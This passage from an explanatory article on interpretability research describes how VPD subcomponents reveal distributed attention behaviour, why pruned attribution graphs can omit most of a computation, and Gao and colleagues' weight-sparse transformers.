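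One pair of subcomponents makes the layer attend to recent tokens. Both are necessary on more than 96% of tokens, and they are strongest in the head that researchers would normally call the previous-token head. But when Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had shown it. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. The behaviour is therefore spread across the layer's heads, and studying only the strongest one would miss part of it.

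Another pair connects verbs such as "is" and "seems" with an earlier "it". The pair helps the model recognise phrases like "it is likely", but sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" several sentences back.

Including queries and keys in the graph lets researchers trace a chain of computation through attention. For example, after "< u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547. The second layer moves information about the opening bracket to "v", mostly because it generally attends to recent tokens and punctuation. This information then helps activate a query for opening brackets in the third layer. The second layer's output therefore affects where the third layer attends, a step that frozen attention hides. Removing the relevant attention outputs at "v" lowered the probability of ">" to 0.015 when done in the second layer and 0.02 when done in the third.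 The link between the two layers is less certain because it is inferred from gradients.

### Whether any component spans layers

Each VPD subcomponent belongs to one matrix, so a component that spans layers has to be built by grouping subcomponents afterwards. The grouping method merges subcomponents that tend to be necessary on the same tokens, if this shortens the overall description of what the model uses. One resulting group contains a subcomponent from the second layer's attention and two from the third's, all necessary mainly on opening angle brackets.

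This doesn't show that the two layers compute something together. Both could read the same bracket from the residual stream. The researchers rarely used grouping and didn't tune it carefully. Grouping also can't join parts that work at different tokens, such as the two halves of an induction circuit. Components have been shown to perform one function across several layers only in the toy networks.

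### What an attribution graph doesn't explain

Pruning the graph can also hide most of a computation. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicts "her" when all others are off, and found six. These form two paths, one that carries the princess's gender to the next word and one that recognises "lost" as a verb that a pronoun may follow. Turning off all the other subcomponents raises the probability of "her" to 0.895.

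But the six subcomponents are sufficient only when all the others are off. When the researchers used a search to choose which of the others to leave on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A set that withstood this kind of test had 150 subcomponents, and even then the probability fell to 0.443. The additional subcomponents probably include many that suppress other predictions. A short path through a pruned graph may therefore be a real part of the computation but omit most of what the model needs to reach its answer.

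Even the larger graph doesn't show what function connects one part to another. Its edges are gradients multiplied by activations, so they measure only how strongly one part influenced another on one prompt. An edge of 2 could come from a part that doubles its input or from one that switches on above a threshold, and these would react differently to a new input. Nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore argue that explaining an attribution graph does not amount to explaining the computation. The same objection applies to CLT graphs, although within one prompt their frozen edges add up to each feature's input.

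Editing the weights is a more demanding test of understanding. The researchers changed the direction in which one subcomponent writes so that the model completed emoticons with "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, but they had chosen a favourable case where a few subcomponents dealt only with emoticons. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

### Training models with sparse weights

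In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights are exactly zero, rather than decomposing a finished model. Each neuron therefore connects to only a few others. They then pruned the models to find the parts responsible for simple tasks. The remaining circuits were small, and many of their neurons matched recognisable concepts.

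Sparser weights made the models easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, although Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The circuits come from specially trained sparse models, and a dense model may solve the same task differently. They have only preliminary results on using sparse models to explain existing dense ones.
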